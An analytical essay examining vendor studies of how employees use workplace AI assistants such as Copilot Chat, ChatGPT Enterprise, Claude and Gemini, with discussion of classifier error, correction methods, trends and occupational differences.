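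Microsoft drops activities with a share below 0.05%, which removes some false detections. The 2% error rate in the contracts example is too high for a typical activity. The pipeline found only 1.68 user-goal activities per conversation, so the average false detection rate across the 332 activities would be about 0.5% even if every match were wrong. But a much lower rate can still put an activity above the 0.05% cutoff. Suppose nobody uses Copilot Chat for a certain activity, but the classifier wrongly detects it in one conversation in 1,000, each time alongside one real activity. Those 105 conversations, counted at half weight, would make up about 0.07% of the user-goal total, so Microsoft would keep the activity.

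The floor also removes real but rare activities, and it doesn't correct confusion between common ones. In the AI applicability score, an activity at 0.04% is not counted, while one at 0.06% counts as much as editing does, before the adjustments for completion and scope. A few dozen wrong labels can therefore move an activity across the floor and change the score of every occupation that involves it.

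### How to correct a share

If people label a sample by hand, researchers can estimate h and f and solve the formula for the true share:

p = (reported share − f) / (h − f)

In the contracts example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or 1%. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With many categories, the two error rates are replaced by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns each label to items from each true category, and the correction solves the equations for all categories together.

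The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the hand-labelled sample had 1,000 messages that are not about contracts, the estimate of f could easily fall between 1.1% and 2.9%, and the corrected share between about 0% and 2%. Error rates from Bing or WildChat would be even less reliable, because they may be wrong for office conversations, and even a very large sample from those sources would not show this.

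Prediction-powered inference is a more direct method. It adjusts the model's share for the whole dataset by the average gap between human and model labels in a random subsample. Say people label 2,000 messages and find 20 about contracts. The model missed 2 of those and wrongly included 40 others, so its count is 38 too high, which makes its share 1.9 percentage points too high. Subtracting that from the model's 2.88% share for the whole dataset gives about 1%.

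For a category this rare and a classifier this noisy, the basic version of the method is less precise than counting only the 20 human labels. It works much better for common categories. For a category with a true share of 25% and the same error rates, its margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the 2,000 human labels alone. A few thousand hand-labelled messages would therefore be enough to put valid error bars on the main findings about editing and information lookup. Neither vendor has published such a correction for its workplace data. Hicke and Tomlinson's reweighting is a partial step, but it corrects an agreement rate rather than a share of use.

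### Inconsistencies in the Microsoft paper

The abstract of the workplace paper refers to "approximately 5.5 million sessions", but about 97% of them belong to the 2025 time series. The headline shares of intent are based on 175,274 messages, which is enough for the purpose but about one-thirtieth of the number in the abstract.

Counts and colleagues twice describe the time series in their discussion section as covering six months, but it ran for 114 days, less than four months. The shift away from information lookup was therefore faster than they suggest. The shorter period, which covers one summer, also makes it harder to tell a lasting trend from a seasonal one.

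The sample used to compare banking, consulting and manufacturing is dated February 2025, while the main work-activity sample covers the same days in February 2026. The 2025 date is most likely a typo. If it isn't, the industry comparison describes a much earlier version of the product.

Counts and colleagues also put that sample at about 52,000 conversations, but the fractional counts for AI actions add up to 58,271, which is impossible because each conversation counts at most once. Sampling on all eight of the stated dates would give 60,000 conversations and resolve the discrepancy. Even then, the user-goal counts equal 87% of the industry conversations but at most 67% of the main sample. Companies with heavy, sustained use may have more conversations that the classifier recognises as work, but the paper doesn't discuss the difference.

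These slips and the two scope cut-offs don't change the broad picture of what people do with Copilot Chat. But if the study's data were open, a reader could resolve each of them in an afternoon.

### Who can check

Outsiders cannot read the conversations behind either workplace study. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it means that only the companies that sell the assistants can check the labels.

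The workplace paper's authors all list Microsoft as their affiliation, and they include all five of the Bing study's authors. Tomlinson also took part in the completion test on WildChat. Three of the ChatGPT Enterprise paper's five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two, the academics David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, took part as paid contractors.

This doesn't make the results wrong. Tomlinson and colleagues published their low kappas in full, though they could have left them out to flatter the product. But a vendor also decides what stays private. In OpenAI's 2025 consumer study, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues report that good interactions had become more than four times as common as bad ones. That figure comes from a classifier that looks for satisfaction in the user's next message, and it is the only classifier whose instructions they don't disclose. For the workplace study,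 OpenAI published the instructions for classifying job titles, but only the list of categories for tasks.

Readers can do some checking with what the companies have released. Microsoft has published the Bing study's figures for each activity and occupation online, and its paper includes the full instructions. Anyone can use these to recompute the applicability scores, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics already uses in its categories of AI exposure. The workplace paper lists the share of every activity above the floor, but it rounds to whole percentages. Most activities therefore appear as 0.00, and a reader can't see which ones barely exceeded the floor.

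Outsiders can also run published instructions on public conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied a work classifier and the categories of asking, doing and expressing to Australian conversations in WildChat, and its definition of "Doing" reuses OpenAI's examples word for word. Studies like this can show how the instructions work on public chats. To learn the error rates for Copilot Chat or ChatGPT Enterprise, someone would have to read a sample of what employees typed, probably at a company whose staff had agreed to it.

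## What do people ask Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat to do?

People mostly ask Copilot Chat to find information or improve a text. Counts and colleagues classified almost 60% of messages from the week of 16 to 22 February 2026 under two broad intents, "Information Inquiry" and "Content Refinement". Only a very inaccurate classifier would produce a lead this large by mistake.

| Broad intents | Share of messages |
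|---|---|
| Information Inquiry and Content Refinement | Almost 60% |
| Content Generation, Programming Assistance and Analytical Reasoning | About 20% |
| Content Summarization, Ideation and Planning, and meetings | About 7% |
| Ambiguous or other | About 8% |
| Informal exchange or entertainment | A little over 2% |

The rows add up to about 97%. Rounding and a few tiny intents, such as "Skill Acquisition", probably make up the difference.

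Counts and colleagues show the share of each broad intent only in a chart, but they print figures for each of 20 job groups. A simple average over those groups gives about 33% for Information Inquiry, 28% for Content Refinement and 11% for Content Generation. These estimates are rough because the average gives real estate staff the same weight as software developers, though the top two do add up to about 60%.

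Among the narrower intents, editing text accounts for almost a quarter of all messages. General information questions come next at about 10%. The rest are much less common, and those with 2% or more include requests for research, technical support, help with faulty code, and new reports or PowerPoint slides. Each conversation supplies only one message, so repeated edits within a conversation did not inflate the editing figure.

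Data analysis, including analysis of Excel files, makes up only 1.5% of messages, and image analysis about half a percent. The data analysis share is surprisingly low for an assistant that comes with a spreadsheet program. This may be partly because some requests, such as asking for a formula for a pasted table, could be counted as programming help. The data also exclude use of Copilot inside spreadsheets.

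### How much of the use is for work

Counts and colleagues estimate that 82% to 89% of use is for work and about 10% is personal. A separate classifier labels each message "Work", "Personal" or "Unclear" based on the message and up to three earlier ones. The researchers don't explain the range, but the lower figure probably treats unclear messages as not work, while the higher one leaves them out. If 82% of messages are work and 10% are personal, the other 8% are unclear, and excluding them gives 82 / (82 + 10), or 89%.

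They also cite the small share of informal exchange and entertainment as confirmation that people use the product for work. This is weak support, because personal use can also fall under intents that look like work. The work classifier's instructions give an example of personal use in which a user has to buy groceries, collect the children from school and find a restaurant on the way back. The same request would most likely count as Information Inquiry on the list of intents. The 10% is therefore a better estimate of personal use than the 2%.

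### People bring tasks, and the assistant informs and advises

In the O\*NET labels, from 105,000 conversations in almost the same week, user goals and AI actions look quite different. Counts and colleagues round the shares to whole percentages:

| Work activity | User goals | AI actions |
|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 22% | 16% |
| Prepare informational or instructional materials | 3% | 5% |
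| Read materials to inform work processes | 3% | 5% |
| Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 2% | Under 0.5% |
| Obtain information about goods or services | 2% | Under 0.5% |
| Provide information to guests, clients or customers | 1% | 9% |
| Assist individuals with paperwork | Under 0.5% | 3% |
| Advise others on the design or use of technologies | Under 0.5% | 3% |

Activities involving gathering data, financial work and administration lean most towards the user's side, while those involving advising, assisting and providing information lean most towards the assistant's. Some labels fit awkwardly because O\*NET describes human jobs. No occupation consists of answering whatever a colleague asks, so the classifier seems to classify the employee as a customer, which would explain the 9% for providing information to "guests, clients, or customers".

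Editing is the most common activity on both the user's side (22%) and the assistant's side (16%). Each conversation counts once, divided among its activities, and the assistant's side usually has more activities, so each gets a smaller share. Measured in conversations, editing comes to about 15,400 on the user's side and 13,800 on the assistant's, a much smaller gap. The difference in percentages therefore doesn't mean that the assistant often declines to edit.

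Those 15,400 are only about 15% of all 105,000 conversations, because the 22% is a share of recognised work. The number of conversations that involve editing must be higher, because those with several goals count only in part. Still, the 22% is not as close to the intent classifier's "almost a quarter" as it looks.

Chatbots also seem to edit well. Singulariki's *Edit written materials or documents*, a web page that combines O\*NET data with Microsoft's Bing figures, reports a 95.2% completion rate for editing. The completion classifier tends to favour concrete tasks like this one, so the rate may overstate how well the assistant does. The page lists only 20 occupations that have editing among their official tasks, so most people who ask Copilot Chat to edit something are presumably doing it as a side task in some other job.

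The averages of 1.68 user goals and 3.26 AI actions per conversation include conversations with no recognised activity. Leaving those out of each average gives roughly 2.5 goals and 4.0 actions. The ratio of AI actions to user goals is then about 1.6, compared with nearly 2 in the published averages. The ratio falls because more conversations have a recognisable AI action than a recognisable work goal. If someone asks about a holiday, the reply may count as providing information even though the user has no work goal.

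Tomlinson and colleagues found about three user goals and six AI actions per conversation in the Bing Copilot data, while the workplace data shows 1.68 user goals. This drop is poor evidence that people ask less of the assistant at work, because the workplace pipeline used a shorter list of candidate activities, which can only lower the count. Office requests may still be narrower than those of the general public.

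### The long tail

The 25 most common activities account for two-thirds of user goals and three-quarters of AI actions. Editing makes up 22% of user goals, and the other 24 activities average less than 2% each. About 140 more activities make up the remaining third of user goals, at about 0.2% each.

The larger activities in this tail resemble ordinary office work. Assessing regulations or policies accounts for 0.9% of user goals, responding to customer problems for 0.7%, developing technical procedures for 0.6%, and preparing financial documents for 0.5%. On the assistant's side, evaluating programs or processes accounts for 0.8% and diagnosing problems with systems or equipment for 0.7%.

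Counts and colleagues take the tail as evidence that people already use the assistant for a wide range of work. That is probably right, but labelling errors make the tail look longer than it is. At the error rate in the earlier example, one false detection per 1,000 conversations, nearly 11% of user goals would be assigned to these 140 activities by mistake, or about a third of the tail. Most of the tail would still be real, but nobody could tell which parts. An activity with a 0.5% share appears in only about 350 conversations, so the individual shares are much less reliable than the total.

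### Why writing and information can both come first

Counts and colleagues write that writing dominates Copilot Chat. They also write that Information Inquiry is still the top intent. Both statements are true, because the answer depends on how finely one divides each kind of request:

| Grouping | Writing | Finding information |
|---|---|---|
| Largest broad intent of each kind | Content Refinement, about 28% | Information Inquiry, about 33% |
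| All broad intents for new or improved text | Refinement and Generation, about 39% | Information Inquiry, about 33% |
| Largest narrow intent of each kind | Editing text, almost 25% | General information questions, about 10% |
| Largest O\*NET activity of each kind (user goals) | Editing, 22% | Reading materials to inform work, 3% |

The broad intents split writing into refinement and generation but keep information as one category, so information is the largest. At the narrower levels, information requests are spread over many categories, such as general questions, questions about the company and product research, while nearly all requests to improve a text fall under editing. Editing is therefore the most common single request at those levels, although employees use the assistant to look things up about a third of the time.

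Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) sorts 105,000 chats from one week in February into four groups, none of which is specifically for writing. Cognitive work, such as analysing information and solving problems, accounts for 49% of the chats, working with people for 19%, producing work for 17% and finding information for 15%. Microsoft describes the 49% as "high-value work that once required deep expertise".

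Microsoft's chart puts 28% of user goals under "Making Decisions and Solving Problems", and much of that is probably editing. The company's four groups follow O\*NET, which counts editing as part of that activity. Singulariki's *Making Decisions and Solving Problems* lists the activity's 11 components, which range from diagnosing health conditions and making legal decisions to altering audio recordings. In the data from Counts and colleagues, the only components besides editing that reach 1% of user goals are implementing procedures, at 2%, and determining operational methods, at 1%.

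If editing also makes up 22% of the chats behind the 49% figure for cognitive work, it accounts for nearly four-fifths of "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" and 45% of all cognitive work. Moving it to "producing work" would raise that group from 17% to 39% and cut cognitive work to 27%. Among the intents, refinement and generation also add up to 39%, although both figures are approximate. The Work Trend Index figures cover only North America, while the sample of Counts and colleagues is global, so the share of editing may differ somewhat. It would have to be far lower for analysis and decisions to make up half of Copilot Chat use.

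### Are people moving away from "chat as search"?

Counts and colleagues also tracked how intents changed from 1 June to 22 September 2025. Information Inquiry fell from 38% of messages to 33%, Content Refinement rose from just under 22% to 28.5%, and Content Generation stayed level. The researchers interpret this as users moving away from "chat as search", or using an assistant in place of a search engine, and towards working on texts with it.

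A falling share doesn't have to mean fewer requests. The number of information requests is the share multiplied by the total number of messages:

information requests = share × total messages

If the total number of conversations had stayed the same, information requests would have fallen by 13%. If the total grew by more than about 15% (38 / 33 − 1), people made more information requests in September than in June, even though the share was lower. The researchers sampled about 310,000 conversations a week regardless of traffic, so it is impossible to tell from their data whether information requests rose or fell.

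Microsoft's figures for investors are a fairly good guide. On its earnings call of 29 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that adoption of Copilot's chat had grown by 50% in a quarter and that "usage intensity" was still rising. It also reported that Purview, its compliance software, had audited 16 billion Copilot interactions, up 72% in a quarter. The table applies different growth rates to 1,000 messages in June:

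| Growth in all messages | Information requests in June | In September | Refinement requests in June | In September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 330 | 220 | 285 |
| 15% | 380 | 380 | 220 | 328 |
| 50% | 380 | 495 | 220 | 428 |
| 72% | 380 | 568 | 220 | 490 |

If messages grew by 50%, information requests rose by 30% and refinement requests nearly doubled. Neither of Microsoft's growth rates measures Copilot Chat messages exactly. Adoption counts people, and the Purview figure may include other Copilot functions and also grows when more customers turn on auditing. The quarter also doesn't exactly match the study's dates. But both rates are more than three times the break-even point, so people very likely used Copilot Chat to look things up more in September than in June.

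Every major use was probably growing, and editing grew fastest. Counts and colleagues caution that the shift may come from growth in other uses rather than less information seeking, but they are less careful elsewhere in the paper, where they describe users as moving "beyond chat-as-search".

The figures can also shift without anyone changing habits, because new users may want different things from existing ones. Suppose the number of users grew by half over the summer, so that a third of September's users were new. Suppose also that the June users kept their old mix of requests and the newcomers sent as many messages each. For the overall shares to reach 33% for information and 28.5% for refinement, only 23% of the newcomers' messages could have been about information, and more than 41% would have had to be about refinement. None of the 20 job groups in the February data is that extreme.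 The lowest share for information is 26%, among marketers, and the highest for refinement is 38%, among real estate staff.

With 72% growth, the newcomers would need about 26% and 38%, which is at the edge of the range across job groups. Only an unusual set of newcomers could explain the whole shift, so some existing users probably changed what they asked for. Following the same people from June to September would settle the question, but the study didn't do this.

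"Search" also describes some of these requests poorly. When Counts and colleagues regrouped their intents to match OpenAI's topics, about a third of "Seeking Information" concerned the user's own company. A web search engine couldn't tell someone what their team decided about a supplier, for example. If company questions grew while general ones shrank, "chat as search" could be in decline even with Information Inquiry holding steady. The trend data cover only the broad intents, so they can't show whether this happened.

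The shift seems to have slowed or stopped after September. In February 2026, Information Inquiry was still the largest intent, and together with Content Refinement it made up almost 60% of messages. Content Refinement must therefore have been below 30%, at most about a point and a half above its September level. Had the summer trend continued for five more months, Content Refinement would have reached about 37% and Information Inquiry would have fallen to about 26%. The February figures come from a separate sample, but the researchers describe using the same classification method for both. The shift looks more like a one-off change during a summer of rapid growth than the start of a long decline in Information Inquiry's share.

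Programming Assistance also lost share over the summer. Counts and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to GitHub Copilot and other assistants inside their coding software, but say that this needs confirmation. Here too, the number of requests may well have risen even as their share fell.

### What Microsoft has published since

Microsoft has not published a newer breakdown of intents for Copilot Chat, but its later figures suggest that volume has kept growing. On its July call, Microsoft (2026) reported that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year and that customers paid for more than 30 million Copilot seats. By October, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), daily users of Copilot had grown by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. If each user sent as many messages as before, Information Inquiry would have to fall from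 33% to under 7% of messages for the number of information requests to shrink.

Microsoft has published some task data for a newer product, Copilot Cowork, an agent that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Cowork became generally available in June 2026. A user might ask it to analyse a dataset and draft an email explaining the results. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) puts analysis-related work at 49% of Cowork tasks in the week of 19 to 26 July, "up from 29%" when analysis is a standalone task.

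Both percentages appear to describe the same week, so the difference between them doesn't seem to be growth over time. The higher one also includes tasks in which analysis is one step among several. A task that combines analysis with an email presumably counts under both headings, so the shares could add up to more than 100%. The analysis figures are also unrelated to the 49% for cognitive work in the Work Trend Index, which is a share of chats.

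Even the lower figure of 29% is far above the shares in Copilot Chat, where data analysis was 1.5% of messages and all of Analytical Reasoning was about 4%. Some of the gap may reflect a looser definition, since Microsoft doesn't explain what counts as "analysis-related". Cowork's early users may also differ from the average employee. Still, it makes sense that analysis would be more common in Cowork, because a chat is enough for getting an answer or a better sentence, while an analysis that takes many steps suits an agent better. If heavier work moves to agents, chat use could tilt further towards quick questions and small edits even as employees use AI for more demanding work overall.

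In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft merged chat, Cowork, its coding tool and its long-running "autopilot" agents into one Copilot product. Anyone who repeats the February measurement will first have to decide which exchanges count as chat.

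## What do people ask ChatGPT Enterprise and other workplace assistants to do?

Writing is the most common use of ChatGPT Enterprise. In Copilot Chat, editing is the most common single request, but information is the largest broad category of intent. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than half of the people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given week used it for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half for "technical digital" work. These are percentages of people, while Microsoft's figures for Copilot Chat are percentages of messages. OpenAI's researchers also counted messages, and some tasks' importance differs greatly between the two counts.

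### Measuring every organisation at six months

The researchers started with a weekly record of organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. The results on workers come from 1,764 of these organisations, whose employees sent 17.4 million messages. To be included, an organisation had to have a workspace still active 26 weeks after adoption. The task results come from 973 of the 1,764.

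Comparing organisations at week 26 of use gives each the same time to learn the assistant. This matters because people probably use a new assistant differently in the first month than in the second year. In any one calendar week, some customers have just started and others have had it for two years, so a wave of new customers could look like a change in everyone's habits.

The sample excludes organisations that gave up the product before week 26, so the results describe customers who kept using it. Organisations also reached week 26 on different dates, which could fall before or after use accelerated in early 2026 among old and new customers alike. Two organisations of the same age may therefore have been at quite different levels of use.

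The task percentages also appear to pool all users and all messages, so a company with 20,000 active users counts for a hundred times as much as one with 200. Chatterji and colleagues give both a pooled figure and an average across firms for job titles, but only one set of figures for tasks, and a few very large customers could be shaping it.

### Reach and message share

User reach and message share are connected:

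message share = user reach × (messages per user of the task ÷ messages per active user)

Here is an invented company with 100 active users who send 1,000 messages in a week, or ten each on average:

| Task | People who do it | Messages each | User reach | Message share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documents | 50 | 8 | 50% | 40% |
| Getting an overview of a topic | 40 | 2 | 40% | 8% |
| Legal questions | 30 | 2 | 30% | 6% |
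| Fixing code | 10 | 30 | 10% | 30% |

Fixing code ranks last of the four tasks by number of users but second by number of messages, because ten programmers send 300 messages between them. The ranking by users is more useful for deciding whom to train, and the ranking by messages for estimating computing costs.

The real data have the same pattern. Many people use assistants for documentation, technical digital work and message drafting, and these tasks account for large shares of messages. Many people also ask for topic overviews or help with business and market research, legal and regulatory questions, and financial and tax questions, but these tasks account for relatively few messages. Message shares also give more weight to the people who send the most messages, including early-career staff.

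A task with a small share of messages can still be important. Someone who learns in two messages that a contract needs a different clause may gain more than someone who spends nine messages on the tone of an email. A long exchange can also mean the assistant kept getting the task wrong. Chatterji and colleagues measure reach and message share separately and say a task can matter economically by either measure.

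Reach is more sensitive to labelling errors than message share, because one wrong label in a week is enough to count a person as a user of that task. The paper doesn't discuss this weakness. Suppose nobody at a company asks a legal question, but the classifier wrongly labels 1% of messages as legal. Legal work would then appear to reach 18% of employees who send 20 messages a week (1 − 0.99²⁰), while making up only 1% of messages. The paper reports the same pattern, high reach with few messages, for legal and financial tasks.

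The classifier's errors probably cluster among people whose work sounds legal, so they would inflate reach less than evenly spread errors would. Error also can't explain the whole pattern, since financial questions are much more widespread in finance and insurance than elsewhere. But without an accuracy score for the classifier, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the measured reach is real.

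### What the task names cover

The second most widespread use, "technical digital work", is probably people asking how to do something with software or a device, such as getting a spreadsheet to ignore blank rows, more than people writing programs. The closest match in the paper's list of categories is "technical digital and electronic", which comes under "how to and procedural guidance", while coding has its own heading.

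"Messages" presumably means the category "private personal message", since the list has no category for business email. The only category with "plan" in its name is "plan design and create", a kind of coding. If "planning" means that category, this widespread use is building new software, not making project plans.

Chatterji and colleagues name the 12 tasks with the widest reach. Sorted by my reading of the category list, they fall into these groups:

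| Kind of request | Tasks among the 12 with the widest reach |
|---|---|
| Writing | Documentation and technical writing; messages; sales and marketing |
| Information | Topic overviews; facts and figures; business and market research |
| Advice | Legal and regulatory; financial and tax |
| How-to help | Technical digital; professional |
| Coding and analysis | Planning (probably of software); data analysis |

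In seven of the 12 categories on OpenAI's list, the user mainly wants to know something. The list divides these requests by subject, so each category looks small next to documentation, which combines a great deal of office writing. Microsoft's broad intents group requests for information together, which helps information rank first.

Messages are more concentrated in the largest categories than reach is, but a substantial share still falls outside the top 12. The chart of messages pools these remaining 40 or more categories into one bar. Chatterji and colleagues take this as evidence that workers apply the assistant to many activities outside the main ones. That is plausible, but some of the pooled categories, such as recipes, fitness and homework, are not office work, so the size of the bar doesn't show how many of its messages are for work.

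### How fast use has grown

The paper measures growth in output tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model generates. Between June 2025 and March 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise customers' output tokens rose about sevenfold, doubling roughly every three months. Among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025, output tokens rose nearly fourfold.

Chatterji and colleagues conclude that about half the growth in output came from existing customers. For every unit of output that customers produced in June, they produced 7 in March, of which 4 came from the June customers and 3 from newer ones. The June customers therefore account for 3 of the 6 added units.

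Tokens are a rough measure of how much people use an assistant, because the count rises when replies get longer as well as when people send more messages. The paper reports growth only in tokens. Growth accelerated at the same time in early 2026 for organisations that had adopted at different dates, so Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected all customers at once. A better model or a new feature could explain this, though they don't identify a cause.

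The mix of tasks seems to have been fairly stable. OpenAI's earlier report, *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work*, found that writing, research, programming and analysis made up most messages in a department's first three months. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published alongside the paper in August 2026, found that writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT in a sample of more than 10 million enterprise messages. It also found that by June 2026 Codex, OpenAI's agent, generated 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens, although ChatGPT had generated the overwhelming majority during the period the paper covers. The paper is therefore a good description of workplace chat, but not of these customers' overall use by mid-2026.

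### Business use of Claude

Anthropic's main evidence on how businesses use Claude comes from API traffic. In the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude use, Anthropic compared a large part of this traffic with conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product. Coding was prominent in both, but more so in the API traffic, which also had more office and administrative work. Claude.ai had more writing and education.

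Anthropic distinguishes automation, in which the user hands a task over, from augmentation, in which the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback. Automation made up 77% of business use through the API, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. Anthropic's summary of the findings said that "major labor market implications could be on the horizon".

The 77% automation rate shows that companies have built programs that send work to Claude, but I wouldn't take it as evidence that employees with a chat window prefer to delegate. A program that sends an invoice to Claude and stores the reply has no user to discuss it with, so API traffic will look automated almost by definition. In the next edition, based on data from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) attributes the high rate of automation to the "programmatic nature" of API traffic. On Claude.ai, augmentation had by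 then risen slightly to just over half of conversations.

That edition sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations and 1 million API calls, according to the news site iAfrica. The ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of the conversations and almost a third of the API traffic, and much of this was coding. The Claude.ai conversations covered more than 3,000 different work tasks. Claude's business use is therefore more technical than Copilot Chat's, but it also includes many less common tasks.

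The June 2026 edition comes closer to office work. Anthropic (2026) labelled conversations in Claude's chat and in Cowork, its agent product (not the same as Microsoft's Copilot Cowork), by the main thing that Claude produced:

| Main output | Share of work conversations | Share of personal conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and reports | 20% | 6% |
| Explanations | 9% | 25% |
| Email drafts | 7% | Not among the most common |
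| Analyses and summaries | 6% | Not among the most common |

Even on weekdays, about 35% of the conversations were personal, so a classifier separated out the work conversations. Among these, documents were the most common output, followed by explanations and email. The top four outputs accounted for only 42% of work conversations, and the rest were spread over more than 25 other types.

### What Google's Gemini study covers

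*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) studied 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, drawn in roughly equal numbers from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google's search engine and the Gemini API. It excluded Google Workspace, the Gemini Enterprise platform and the content of all paid API requests. It therefore covers no assistant that an employer administers, and it acknowledges that it may under-represent professional use.

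Almost 99% of the API requests were for work, compared with about 14% of conversations in the app and AI Mode. Iscenko and colleagues apply the 14% to the two products' monthly users and estimate that 135 million to 260 million people use them for work. This treats a share of conversations as a share of people. If every user had one work conversation for every six personal ones, only 14% of conversations would be for work, even though every user used the products for work. The number of people who use Gemini for work could be far higher than the study's range, or lower if a small group has most of the work conversations.

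The study's main finding about work is that people use Gemini for tasks from many occupations, but typically for only a small share of each occupation's tasks. For 68% of occupations, at least 50 people each used Gemini for related tasks. The study counts a task as covered if at least 25 people used Gemini for it. Among occupations with at least one covered task, the median share of tasks covered was 21%.

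The 21% depends heavily on how much data the researchers had. A task that few people do may never reach 25 users in a two-week sample, even if all of them use AI for it. Iscenko and colleagues found that around 30% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks covered. They cite 36% from Anthropic's first study and 49% from Anthropic's combined reports, but caution that the methods differ. Coverage tends to rise with more data, so 21% is better read as a minimum.

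They also sorted work use by the role people gave the AI: automating a task, drafting part of it, reviewing and refining, discussing ideas, or finding information. Analytical tasks that no fixed set of rules can capture made up about 65% of work interactions. People tried to automate the task from start to finish in fewer than 10% of these interactions, compared with more than a quarter of those involving routine mental tasks.

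This seems to contradict Anthropic's figures, but much of the gap comes from definitions. If someone asks for a first draft of a tender and plans to rewrite half of it, Google's researchers would count partial drafting, while Anthropic's would probably count automation. Google also labelled groups of similar conversations, averaging about 27 each, so a few attempts at full automation could go uncounted in a group that is mostly drafting. The sample also leaves out paid business traffic, where automation is most likely. The study is decent evidence of how people use a free chatbot for work, but it provides little evidence of how much work companies are automating.

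### Where the products agree, and why their percentages don't compare

Writing and seeking information are the most common uses of Copilot Chat, ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude at work, followed by a long list of smaller uses. The three companies built their categories separately and sell to different customers, so other office assistants probably show a similar pattern. Coding is the most common use in business traffic through the Claude API, but customers' software sends those requests.

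The percentages are another matter:

| Source | Whose use | What the researchers count | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and colleagues | Employees with Copilot Chat, in one calendar week | One message from each conversation, for intents | Microsoft's intents |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Employees with ChatGPT Enterprise, six months after adoption | Every message, or every weekly user | OpenAI's tasks |
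| Anthropic, June 2026 | Users of Claude's chat and Cowork | Conversations | Main output |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Customers' software using the API | API traffic | Tasks, and automation or augmentation |
| Iscenko and colleagues | Users of the Gemini app, AI Mode and the free API | Conversations and API requests, labelled in groups | Tasks, and the role of the AI |

If an employee pastes in an email to a supplier and asks for a shorter version, Microsoft's intent classifier would label the request "Content Refinement". OpenAI's would probably label it a private personal message, and Anthropic's an email draft. Google's would match it to a task from some occupation and label the AI's role as reviewing and refining. Only Microsoft's and Google's labels would show that the employee had already written the email.

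The unit researchers count affects the results as much as the categories they use. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, its coding agent, contains a single user prompt. If researchers counted messages, a typical post written in chat or Cowork would therefore count 13 times as much as one written in Claude Code.

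Even OpenAI's figures for its two workplace subscriptions can't be compared directly. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study of ChatGPT Business, classifies messages as generic, belonging to the sender's occupation, or belonging to someone else's. The email to the supplier would be classified as a message in the ChatGPT Enterprise figures and as generic work in the ChatGPT Business figures, so shares from one can't be converted into shares from the other.

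## How does use differ between occupations and industries?

In each of the 20 occupational groups in the data from Counts and colleagues, finding information and improving text together account for 54% to 68% of Copilot Chat messages. The groups differ in how they divide their messages between the two, and in how much programming they do. The table gives nine of the groups:

| Occupational group | Information Inquiry | Content Refinement | Content Generation | Programming Assistance |
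|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software Development & IT | 37% | 17% | 7% | 20% |
| Research & Data Analysis | 34% | 21% | 8% | 16% |
| Engineering & Architecture | 39% | 19% | 8% | 10% |
| Financial Services & Analysis | 34% | 28% | 9% | 5% |
| Legal & Compliance | 35% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| Healthcare & Medical Services | 31% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Government & Public Administration | 29% | 34% | 13% | 2% |
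| Marketing & Advertising | 26% | 35% | 15% | 2% |
| Real Estate & Property Management | 30% | 38% | 11% | 0% |

Software staff send a smaller share of editing requests than marketers do, and only a little of that gap arises because programming takes up part of their total. Without the programming messages, Content Refinement would still be only 21% of what software staff send, against 36% for marketers. Software staff also do surprisingly little programming in Copilot Chat, probably because many of them have a separate coding assistant.

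Counts and colleagues grouped the intents by how their shares vary across occupations. Information Inquiry, Programming Assistance and Analytical Reasoning fall into one cluster, and Content Refinement and Content Generation into another, so occupations differ in whether people mainly bring questions or text. The paper's claim that "many occupations" refine content more than they look things up is overstated, since this is true of five groups out of 20, with sales staff tied at 30% for each activity.

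### Banks, consultancies and manufacturers

An industry employs a mix of occupations, so industries should differ less than occupations do. Programming makes up 9.39% of Copilot Chat messages in manufacturing and 5.25% in consulting, a much narrower range than the 0% to 20% across occupational groups. Information Inquiry makes up more than 30% of messages in banking, consulting and manufacturing. Compared with the average of 37 industries, manufacturing has a larger share of messages for looking things up and a smaller share for refining text.

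The low figure for consulting is surprising because Microsoft's category includes IT services as well as business advice. Here too, its programmers may be working in other software.

Chatterji and colleagues found that writing documentation, getting technical help and drafting messages rank near the top of ChatGPT Enterprise use in all the major industries. Financial and tax questions are much more common among users in finance and insurance than elsewhere, as is business and market research to a lesser degree. Sales and marketing tasks are more common among users in retail, information and entertainment than in manufacturing. The industries differ much less when use is counted by messages instead of users.

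Part of that may be an effect of the measure used. Suppose every user sends 20 messages a week, and 60% of an insurer's users send two about tax, against 20% of a retailer's. User reach differs by 40 percentage points. Message share is 6% at the insurer and 2% at the retailer, a gap of only four points, although the insurer's figure is three times as high on both measures. The industries would look much more alike on a chart of message shares even if their work were no more similar.

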